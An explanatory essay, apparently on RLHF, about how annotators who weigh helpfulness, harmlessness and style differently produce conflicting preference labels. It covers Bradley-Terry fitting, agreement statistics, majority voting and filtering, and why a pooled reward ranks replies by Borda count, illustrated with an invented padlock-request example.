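# Conflicting preference labels: how annotators' differing weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and style affect a single reward signal

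## How preference labels become one reward, and how careful annotators come to disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chat model on people's judgments of its replies. A person, called an annotator, reads a prompt and two possible replies and records which reply is better, sometimes noting how much better or calling a tie. This record is a preference label. Developers use many of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any reply. They then train the chat model to write replies that score well.

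RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes two others: learning from worked examples, and a newer stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference labels matter most where there is no answer key, such as in judging tone, length, or how far to go along with a doubtful request.

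Two annotators can agree on what two replies are like and still prefer different ones, because one cares more about helpfulness (how well a reply does what the user asked for) and the other cares more about harmlessness (how well it avoids contributing to harm to the user or to others). The usual reward model still gives each reply a single score, and there is no agreement on what that score should be when the labels conflict.

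### From two replies to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote good replies to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt. Each pair of replies in a ranking gives one comparison, so four replies give six comparisons and nine give 36. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which reply in each pair the contractor had preferred, then used reinforcement learning to train the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores higher.

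Newer systems vary the steps. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026). Language models also supply many of the labels. According to Lambert, nobody outside the leading laboratories knows what mix of human and AI labels they currently use, but the laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

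The step from labels to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Write r(A) for the reward of reply A and r(B) for the reward of reply B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two replies have equal rewards, the predicted probability that an annotator chooses reply A is one half, and it rises towards one as A's reward increases relative to the other's. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every reply to a prompt would not change it. Neither the scores nor the labels therefore measure how good a reply is in absolute terms. As Lambert points out, the "chosen" reply is only better than the alternative shown with it, and both may be wrong.

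Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 60 pick A. Training looks for the reward gap that makes those 100 labels most probable, which means minimising −60 ln P − 40 ln(1 − P), where P is the model's probability that an annotator prefers A. The minimum lies at P = 0.6. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

An even split would give a gap of 0, and a 90/10 split a gap of 2.20. A pair rarely gets 100 labels, and many get only one, so the reward model has to estimate the split from similar prompts. The gap it learns would approach 0.41 given plenty of data and a flexible enough model.

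Two different groups of annotators produce the same reward gap of 0.41 between responses A and B. In the first, every annotator finds A slightly better and would pick it six times in ten. In the second, 60% of annotators would always pick A and 40% would always pick B. The Bradley-Terry model describes the first group, because it assumes one underlying score with some randomness around it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists differences between annotators as one way real data violate the model.

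The reinforcement learning step can then widen the split a great deal. Developers maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with a coefficient β that sets the penalty's strength. Under this objective, the ideal chat model multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(reward/β). If the starting model gives A and B equally often, a reward gap of 0.41 reproduces the annotators' 60/40 split when β = 1. When β = 0.1, the same gap makes A about 58 times as likely as B, which is a split of roughly 98/2.

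Reproducing the split would not please everyone either. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine users split 51 to 49 between two answers to a subjective question. A model that always gives the more popular answer leaves 49% of users unhappy all of the time, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its support leaves everyone unhappy about half of the time.

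The reward model cannot tell the two crowds apart because it is not given the information that separates them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the annotator's identity or the criterion behind the label, as when a developer merges labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness and doesn't keep track of which is which. A pooled reward is a reward model fitted to everyone's labels together, with no record of who gave them or by which criterion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against reading its score as a neutral "human preference", since the score also depends on which comparisons the developer sampled and which loss function they chose.

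### Different weights on qualities that everyone sees alike

Annotators can give opposite labels for three reasons. They may agree about the qualities of each reply but weigh them differently, they may perceive a quality differently, or one of them may have made an error. Better instructions might prevent errors without resolving a considered difference in priorities.

A simple formula captures the difference in weights. Let an annotator value a reply at

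u = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on helpfulness. Barreto and colleagues use the general form, in which a person's reward is a sum of shared features of the reply, each multiplied by that person's own weight. The features describe the reply and are the same for everyone, while the weights describe the person.

In an invented example, a user asks how to open the padlock on a storage unit without the key. The *full answer* lists the tools and explains how to pick the lock. The *partial safe answer* explains how a tenant who can show a contract can get the storage company or a locksmith to open the unit, and what to bring. The *refusal* declines to help. All annotators agree on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores in the table, which run from 0 to 1, but 60% of them have w = 0.9 and 40% have w = 0.1.

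| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Value at w = 0.9 (60% of annotators) | Value at w = 0.1 (40% of annotators) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Partial safe answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

For the partial answer at w = 0.9, the sum is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

Setting two answers' values equal gives the weight at which a preference flips. For the full and the partial answer, w = 0.8w + 0.9(1 − w), so w = 0.9/1.1 = 0.82, and anyone who puts a higher weight on helpfulness prefers the full answer. Annotators prefer the full answer to the refusal above w = 0.50, and the partial answer to the refusal above w = 0.11. An annotator with a weight between 0.11 and 0.82 would therefore rank the partial answer first. Nobody in this population has such a weight, although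 every annotator values the partial answer within 0.09 of their favourite.

Suppose each annotator always picks the reply they value more. All three pairs then split 60/40: the full answer beats the partial answer, the partial answer beats the refusal, and the full answer beats the refusal. Fitted alone, each pair would give a reward gap of 0.41. The three gaps cannot all be 0.41, because the gap between the full answer and the refusal must equal the sum of the other two. With equally many labels on each pair, the best fit puts the partial answer 0.27 below the full answer and 0.27 above the refusal, for a total gap of 0.54. The pooled reward ranks the full answer first and the refusal last, which matches their order by Borda count (the average share of comparisons that a reply wins). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders match in general.

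These labels don't record how strong each preference is. When the full answer beats the partial one, the majority gets a reply it values 0.09 more, and the minority gets one it values 0.79 less. When the partial answer beats the refusal, the majority gains 0.71 and the minority loses 0.01. The labels split 60/40 in both cases. Some annotation schemes ask whether a preference is slight or significant, which recovers some of this information. Even then, adding up gains and losses across people assumes that 0.1 means the same to both groups, which no set of labels can establish.

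Pairwise labels also don't reveal that there are two groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that unlabelled comparisons of two replies cannot identify the underlying types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more replies. In the padlock example, the two groups would produce only two complete rankings, one the exact reverse of the other, and the partial answer would never come first. If everyone were instead mildly unsure, many different orders would appear. But when the rankings are split into anonymous pairs, both populations can show the same 60/40 split. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a single label also doesn't show which quality decided the choice or how much each one counted.

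An annotator's w is partly a personal trait, but developers also try to set it through their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, then to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same company therefore asked for a high w at one stage and a low w at another. Lambert lists as an open question whether paid annotators follow such instructions or fall back on their own values.

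Style adds a third term to the formula, v × style, where "style" might measure length, formatting or warmth and v is the annotator's weight on it. Unlike w, v can be negative, since a quality such as length pleases some readers and annoys others. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from real data in which a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Annotators disagreed about whether the 356-word reply or the 53-word reply was better. If two replies are equally helpful and harmless, the sign of v decides the label. Even a small style preference can change the label when the other two terms nearly balance. In the padlock example, the majority would switch from the full answer to the partial one if their style term favored the partial answer by 0.10.

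Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in two datasets of human labels into ten categories under four headings: underspecified requests, response style, refusals, and errors in the replies. They focus on *diverging preferences*, where annotators choose opposite replies and at least one of the choices is more than slight. These made up 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The padlock request belongs with the refusals. A real prompt of that type asked for the design of a video game about overthrowing the United States government; one model declined, and the other engaged enthusiastically.

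### Different perceptions of the same reply

The weights formula assumes that every annotator rates the partial answer's harmlessness at 0.9. Someone who has worked in a storage facility might think that its description of the proof a tenant needs would help thieves, and rate its harmlessness at 0.1. If that person weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally (w = 0.5), the partial answer scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 and the refusal scores 0.50, so the label goes to the refusal. An annotator who rates the partial answer's harmlessness at 0.9 gives the same label if they put little weight on helpfulness (w = 0.1).

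People perceive harm differently even when they rate the same material. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts of middling to high harm, including one asking which objects the academic literature documents in self-harm incidents. Annotators with more experience of online toxicity tended to see more harm, and more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to see less. Taken alone, these traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, too little to predict an individual's rating, while features of the prompts explained about 27%.

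The study collected ratings of prompts, whereas preference labels are about replies. It also shows how hard it is to separate what raters perceive from how much weight they give it. The instructions asked participants to rate by their own values. One person's higher score may reflect a belief that injury is more likely, while another's may reflect greater concern about the kind of injury. "Harmlessness" combines several qualities, and a difference in how people weight those qualities looks to an observer like a difference in perception.

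Annotators also have to judge what the user wanted, and they are usually guessing, because they don't see what the user would have typed next. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers had not written the prompts and could misread the intention behind them. Suppose a user asks only, "What's the best way to get to Cambridge?" One reply gives trains from London. The other is a clarifying question, "Cambridge in England or in Massachusetts, and where are you starting from?" Say that a direct answer is worth 1 if it hits the right city and 0 if it misses, and that the clarifying question is worth 0.7 either way, because it leads to the right answer after a delay. An annotator who thinks it 80% likely that the user meant England prefers the direct answer, while one who thinks it 60% likely prefers the question. The two may still agree on how bad a wrong answer is and how annoying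 it is to be asked.

### Error, and a measure that does not detect it

Some labels are wrong even by the annotator's own standards. People misread a reply, tire late in a shift or click the wrong button. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Annotators contradicting themselves is the clearest sign of error, but they may also do so because they rate two replies almost equally, as the cautious group does with refusal (0.90) and partial answer (0.89).

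Annotators' errors can be systematic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an annotator may reward confidence when the answer is false. If many annotators share that habit, they will agree on wrong labels, and the reward model will learn the habit as if it were a preference, so agreement doesn't prove that labels are accurate. An annotator who spots a false statement can also be outnumbered by several who missed it.

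Researchers usually report how far annotators agree with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who both say "fine" to nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce and asks how much of the remaining room the annotators filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

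A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) measures agreement among four LLM judges (language models that score replies in place of people) with Fleiss' kappa, a variant that handles more than two judges. The judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to its source, but chance alone would have produced 74.7% agreement. They beat chance by 9.6 points out of a possible 25.3, which gives a kappa of 0.379.

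For human preference labels, the figures are often about that size or lower. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 and 0.389 for their two datasets, using a weighted version that penalises slight disagreements less than direct contradictions. Annotators still disagree when asked about a single quality. For *SHARD* (2026), a study of safety training, three annotators per pair judged which reply was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmless. Kappa on helpfulness was 0.48, conventionally "moderate". The weight an annotator gives to harmlessness should not affect an answer about helpfulness alone, so differences in perception or error presumably explain much of the remaining disagreement, though the sample was only 50 pairs.

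A low kappa cannot distinguish annotator error from stable disagreement. Two annotators drawn at random from the padlock population will agree on whether the full answer is better than the refusal if both come from the majority (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%) or both come from the minority (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%), for a total of 52%. Because 60% of all labels favour the full answer, chance agreement is also 52%, so kappa is exactly 0. We would expect the same kappa if the annotators had chosen their labels by tossing a biased coin, but here none of them has misread anything and each would give the same label again tomorrow.

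Researchers and developers hold five main views on how to handle such labels when training needs one reward. Some regard most disagreement as error and would reduce it with clearer instructions, better screening and majority votes. Others accept that annotators differ but consider the pooled reward a workable compromise. A third group would have annotators score helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so that the developer must deliberately choose how to weight them. A fourth wants the reward to preserve the disagreement, either by predicting a spread of scores for each reply or by adapting to the individual user. A fifth would settle contested cases with an explicit rule, written in advance, about when the model should answer, refuse or ask.

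## The case for treating disagreement as error

Treating conflicting labels as errors assumes that every comparison has an intended answer. Sometimes the facts determine it, as when only one reply gives the right train time. Otherwise the developer decides it, for example by specifying what the model should do when a user wants to open a padlock without the key. In both cases the annotator's job is to apply a standard, and annotators make mistakes when they are tired, lack knowledge or have incomplete instructions. Filling the gaps in the instructions and collecting more votes should therefore bring the labels closer to the intended answers.

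Some of the best evidence for this view comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study whose method InstructGPT followed. The researchers compared pairs of summaries themselves and agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. On pairs they had discussed, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion would be unlikely to remove firm differences in taste, so much of the original disagreement was probably oversight. The 95% figure may overstate the case a little, since colleagues on one project share an aim and sometimes defer to each other.

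Written instructions can have a similar effect on strangers. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 among annotators who gave their personal feeling and 0.78 among those who applied detailed guidelines. A control group was asked whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech" but was given only a short definition. Its kappa was 0.15, so mentioning a standard without spelling it out evidently did little to raise agreement.

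### From written guidelines to a filtered dataset

Developers usually begin with guidelines that rank the qualities of a reply. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, but made an exception for a reply that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. The exception did not cover high-stakes tasks such as medical or legal advice. The guidelines for Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) put overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness, clarity, length and complexity of language. They omit harmlessness because annotators skip any request for unsafe content, even one framed as fiction.

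The developer then chooses annotators and calibrates them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues compared candidates' labels with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers drew 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool, showed labellers where they disagreed, and dismissed the weakest performers. It is unclear how much screening contributes, since InstructGPT's screened labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

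After that, several people label each pair, if the budget allows. Most InstructGPT comparisons got a single label, for reasons of cost. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected three to five labels for most pairs, on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Their procedure for turning these into one label has four steps:

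1. Keep the three labels that lie closest together.
2. Discard the pair if those three labels span more than two points.
3. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Leave the pair out of training if the result is zero.

If the labels are −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, the first step leaves −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the pair is discarded. Removing the 10% of pairs that exceeded the limit on spread and the 22% with an overall preference of zero left 7,118 pairs. Wang and colleagues used much the same procedure for HelpSteer3, producing more than 40,000 pairs with over 6,400 annotators.

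Other recent teams filter more strictly or give most of the work to language models. For *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, annotators first had to match professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and the researchers trained only on pairs with an agreement-based confidence above 95%. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft a guideline for each pair. Human annotators corrected and applied the guideline, using a search engine to check facts. Several LLM judges then voted on similar pairs, using the human labels as examples. The team kept 26 million of 40 million pairs.

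Liu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter reward model averages 75.2 across seven benchmarks, ahead of the best earlier open reward model in their comparison, a 70-billion-parameter model that averages 73.8. When they removed parts of the pipeline, they found that the human labels and the strict protocol both mattered. But these benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model picks the reply already marked as better, so careful curation raises scores that don't measure what happens to people who sincerely preferred the other reply.

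### What five votes do to an error and to a split

Suppose that reply A really is better than reply B and that each annotator recognises this with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A majority of five is right when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. With nine annotators, it is right 90% of the time.

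Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 60% of people sincerely prefer A and 40% sincerely prefer B. If the developer draws five of them at random, the same formula with 0.6 in place of 0.7 gives A a majority 68% of the time. A reward model fitted to single labels would learn the gap of 0.41 from the 60/40 split, while one fitted to majority labels would learn a gap of ln(0.683/0.317) = 0.77.

A stricter developer might keep only the pairs on which all five annotators agree. This filter multiplies the original gap by exactly five, because the odds that a unanimous panel favors A are the single-label odds raised to the fifth power.

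| Labels used for training | Share for A if A is better and annotators are 70% accurate | Reward gap | Share for A if 60% sincerely prefer A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 70% | 0.85 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of five | 84% | 1.64 | 68% | 0.77 |
| Unanimous panels of five only | 99% | 4.24 | 88% | 2.03 |

If the disagreement is error, the labels get closer to the truth with each row. If it is a sincere split, the population stays at 60/40 while the training labels move towards 88/12, and reinforcement learning then widens the gap further. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.1, majority voting raises the odds in A's favour from 58 to 1 to about 2,100 to 1. The developer sees only the labels and cannot tell whether a 3–2 vote reflects error or a sincere split. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of research on variation in human labels, notes that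 models trained on aggregated labels earn the same reward for a decisive choice whether annotators mostly agreed or not.

Even when labellers disagree because of errors, majority voting may help less than the formula predicts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the most common label among three labellers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. If each labeller had independently matched a fixed right answer 72% of the time, the majority would have matched it 81% of the time. Voting does not correct a misunderstanding that most of the labellers share. The researchers' choices were also an imperfect standard, since the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on the summaries they had compared most.

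Filtering also makes agreement statistics hard to interpret, because deleting disagreement raises kappa whatever caused the disagreement. Wang and colleagues report that kappa for HelpSteer2 rose from 0.489 on the raw labels to 0.843 after the trimming and the limit on spread, and to 0.878 after they also dropped the zeros. They take this as a sign of reliable data. But if annotators could choose only A or B, any five labels would include at least three identical ones, so keeping the closest three would produce a kappa of 1 even if everyone had tossed a coin. The effect is smaller on the seven-point scale, but still present.

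The padlock example shows what can go missing. Take a panel with three annotators from the majority and two from the minority. The majority finds the full answer slightly better than the partial one (0.90 against 0.81), so its members record a 1 for the full answer. The minority finds it much worse (0.10 against 0.89) and records −3. The labels are 1, 1, 1, −3 and −3. Under the HelpSteer2 procedure the three 1s survive with a spread of zero, the two strong objections count as outliers, and the pair enters the training set as an undisputed slight preference for the full answer. The average of all five labels is −0.6, which would have favoured the partial answer. (In practice HelpSteer's annotators might well have skipped the padlock request as unsafe.)

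The evidence on whether filtering improves the reward model is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results in which reward models trained on three older, noisier datasets scored no more than 60% on a set of difficult chat comparisons, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and replies, so filtering can't explain the whole difference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that attempts to filter generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out, and dropping the workers with the poorest agreement did not help.

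### What guidelines can settle

Guidelines are more powerful than votes when annotators disagree about priorities, because they can replace the annotators' own weights rather than only reinforce them. Under InstructGPT's evaluation rule, the partial answer to the padlock question beats the full one because it is far more harmless (0.9 against 0) and only a little less helpful. It also beats the refusal, under the rule's exception, because it is much more helpful and only slightly less harmless. If annotators from both groups followed the rule, they would give these labels and the 60/40 splits would disappear. The partial answer would then replace the full answer, which the pooled reward had ranked first.

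If the developer had instead told everyone to put helpfulness first, the same annotators would have agreed just as completely on the full answer. Their agreement shows that they followed the instruction, not that the developer chose the right one. Still, a developer can legitimately decide the priority between helpfulness and harmlessness, and some now publish their decision as a behaviour policy for their models.

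Length and tone are different, because the right choice depends on who is asking. In HelpSteer3, annotators who consider two replies tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. For the question about gold and silver necklaces, that rule would favour the 53-word reply over the 356-word one if the two seemed otherwise equal. Even if every annotator applied it consistently, the developer would not learn whether this user wanted a quick verdict or a full comparison. Such a rule also doesn't keep length out of the labels. Wang and colleagues told annotators that in most cases length should have no direct effect on the ranking, yet found words associated with length in 31.2% of the annotators' written justifications. Some of those comments were legitimate, since the guidelines allow annotators to penalise padding when judging clarity.

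Written guidelines also don't settle every comparison. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes comparisons in which all the written principles favour the same reply from those in which the principles conflict or don't apply. In the second kind, the annotator has to decide. For example, "Take an aspirin" may satisfy a principle of helpfulness, while "See a doctor" satisfies one about referring people to experts. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) reports an analysis in which the priority that principles received in practice varied across datasets and annotators. InstructGPT's labellers also had to decide for themselves, because after the detailed rule about trade-offs, their instructions ended with a direction to use their best judgment.

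A mistake in the guidelines is worse than a gap, because careful annotators will all reproduce it. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward replies that admit uncertainty, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with a clear answer. Adding more annotators would not have revealed the problem, since they would have followed the same instructions.

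### Whose preference the agreement records

Critics object that strict guidelines create agreement by replacing the annotator's preference with the developer's. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The team got the high agreement between coders that it wanted, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have chosen. Kraus and Kroll conclude that where a task draws on people's own experience and beliefs, over-precise definitions damage what researchers set out to measure.

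Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". A vendor's training may also affect the labels. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one company mostly recorded clear preferences, while ratings from another clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have taught its annotators to judge more firmly, although the second company's prompts may have been easier.

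For safety, defenders reply that replacing annotators' own preferences is the goal. Röttger and colleagues point out that a company that moderates posts needs labels that follow its content policy. Defenders apply the same reasoning to a chat model, since what it will explain about locks or explosives shouldn't depend on which contractors labeled the data. They add that outsiders can read a written standard and object to it, which they can't do with the private weights of 40 annotators. In their view, a dataset should either survey people's beliefs or apply one belief consistently, and leaving the choice vague is worse than either because it does neither properly.

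I find no comparable defence for length or warmth, where consistency across users has little value in itself.

Accountability also depends on developers publishing their instructions. Nvidia published the HelpSteer3 guidelines in full, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis showing that after 2022 the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained them. The review recommends releasing each annotator's labels alongside the combined one, and compares this to a court that issues a binding majority ruling and records the dissents. An update to the HelpSteer2 dataset had already included individual annotators' labels. A developer can then train on the majority label while other researchers check whether the same annotators are repeatedly in the minority, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce.

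## The case for one pooled reward

A developer can also leave conflicting labels as they are and fit one reward model to all of them. This is the cheapest option because it needs only one label per pair, no record of who gave it, one reward model to train and one chat model to run. Dissenting labels still affect the reward, because a pair that divides annotators 60/40 produces a smaller reward gap than one that divides them 90/10. Supporters accept that some users will get a reply they would not have chosen, but argue that the outcome is acceptable for the average user.

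Average utility makes that claim precise. Each person values a reply at some number, and the best reply has the highest average across the population. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends this standard as following from widely accepted axioms, but notes that the supporting theorem concerns gambles over outcomes, while its own utilities describe fixed outcomes. Other standards can rank replies differently. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) compare a reply worth 2 to every annotator with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities ranks the first higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

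In the padlock example, the partial answer is best by either standard. Its average utility is 0.84, compared with 0.58 for the full answer and 0.42 for the refusal, and it gives the worse-off group far more utility than either alternative. A pooled reward that served the average user would rank it first. Whether the pooled reward does so depends on how annotators turn their values into choices.

### Why a pooled fit ranks replies by Borda count

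Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled fit ranks replies by Borda count, assuming that labels are unlimited and spread evenly over all pairs of replies, and that the reward model can give each reply whatever score fits best.

The proof is short. Suppose the reward model raises the score of reply y a little. The fit improves if y wins more often than the model predicts, and gets worse if y wins less often. At the best fit neither raising nor lowering the score helps, so predicted and actual wins must balance:

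average over rivals z of logistic(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of P(y preferred to z).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side increases with r(y), and every reply is compared with the same set of replies if we count a comparison of a reply with itself as a tie. One reply therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

If the padlock annotators always pick the reply they value more, the full answer beats the partial answer and the refusal 60% of the time each. The fitted reward gaps of 0.27 and 0.54 predict 57% and 63%, so each prediction is off by about three percentage points, but their average is correct.

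Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. A score based on wins makes sense for a tournament organiser, who wants to know who wins most. But with preference labels, a slight preference counts the same as a strong one if the annotator always picks the favourite. The full answer then ranks first, even though its average utility is only 69% of the partial answer's.

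Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The pooled reward therefore favours responses that leave it out. This spares the majority a small annoyance but may deprive a poorer student of information they need to afford college.

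### When the order matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks replies by average utility if each person's deviations from that average are independent across replies and follow the same distribution for every reply. A deviation here is the difference between how much one person values a reply and how much people value it on average. They also require that the deviations for two replies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, which is true of normally distributed noise. Passing moods and careless reading might come close to meeting these conditions.

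Differences in weights do not. If w is a person's weight on helpfulness, their departure from the average is

(w − average w) × (helpfulness − harmlessness).

The average w among the padlock annotators is 0.58. For the full answer, whose helpfulness exceeds its harmlessness by 1, the departures are +0.32 in the majority and −0.48 in the minority. For the partial answer, whose two qualities are nearly equal, they are −0.03 and +0.05. The spread is ten times as wide for the full answer as for the partial one, so the departures are not identically distributed. They are not independent either, because each person's departure on the refusal is their departure on the full answer with the sign changed. The condition therefore fails when some replies trade one quality for the other and some don't, which are exactly the cases this disagreement is about.

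Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only the order of the replies. *The Sign Estimator* points out that two rewards that put replies in the same order are guaranteed to produce the same trained model only if the developer drops the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, the sizes of the gaps between the replies' rewards also matter.

A better way of interpreting the labels would not solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method which turns comparisons into one utility per reply will put the average utilities of some population in the wrong order, even with unlimited labels. In the padlock population, for example, the majority gains 0.09 and the minority loses 0.79 when the full answer replaces the partial one. Suppose that in a second population the majority gains 0.79 and the minority loses 0.09. Firm annotators give 60/40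 labels in both cases, but the partial answer is 0.26 better on average in the first population and the full answer is 0.44 better in the second. A method that uses only the labels must therefore rank the two answers the same way for both populations.

### What noisy choices reveal

Giving each annotator their own Bradley-Terry rule is more realistic than assuming they always pick their favourite, however small the margin. Someone who values A above B by an amount d picks A with probability logistic(βd), where β measures how strongly the choice depends on d. This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β in earlier sections.

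When β = 5, a majority annotator, who values the full answer 0.09 above the partial one, now picks it only 61% of the time. A minority annotator, who values the partial answer 0.79 above the full one, picks the partial answer 98% of the time. Out of 100 labels, the 60 from the majority split about 37 to 23 in favour of the full answer, while almost all 40 from the minority go to the partial one, so the partial answer wins 63 to 37.

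| Reply | Average utility | Average win rate, firm choices | Fitted reward, firm choices | Average win rate, β = 5 | Fitted reward, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.49 | −0.62 |
| Partial safe answer | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.31 | −1.12 |

Rewards in the table are relative to the partial answer. The annotators' values were the same in both halves, and the reward model received no information about the two groups. Noise in the labels for near-ties caused the difference. When a group barely cares, its votes split and mostly cancel out, while a group that cares a great deal votes the same way every time. The win rate therefore reflects some of the strength of preference that single labels don't record.

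For small gaps, logistic(βd) is close to the straight line 1/2 + βd/4. The average of a linear function over people equals its value at their average gap, so the win rate directly measures the difference in average utility. For larger gaps the curve flattens, so strong preferences count for less than their full weight. At β = 5, the pooled reward ranks the two answers correctly but puts the partial answer only 0.62 above the full one, about half the 1.31 that a reward tracking average utility would give on the same scale.

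This result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The full answer overtakes the partial one in average utility when the helpfulness-first share of annotators reaches 90%. The pooled reward starts to rank the full answer higher at 86% with β = 5, and at 50% with firm choices. With the 60/40 split, making annotators sharper doesn't end the partial answer's lead until β reaches about 38, at which point an annotator would have to notice a difference of 0.09 about 97% of the time.

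Developers who want cleaner labels can screen and train annotators to be more consistent with themselves, but this raises β and so removes some of the evidence about how much annotators care. Reducing each pair to its majority label before fitting has a similar effect, so the case for pooling applies to the raw labels. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model fitted to majority labels ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win, a voting rule called Copeland. At β = 20, the partial answer has a higher average win rate than the full answer, 0.63 to 0.56. But the full answer wins their direct contest 51 to 49 and also beats the refusal, so with enough votes per pair, a model fitted to majority labels would rank it first.

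### How the other replies affect the score

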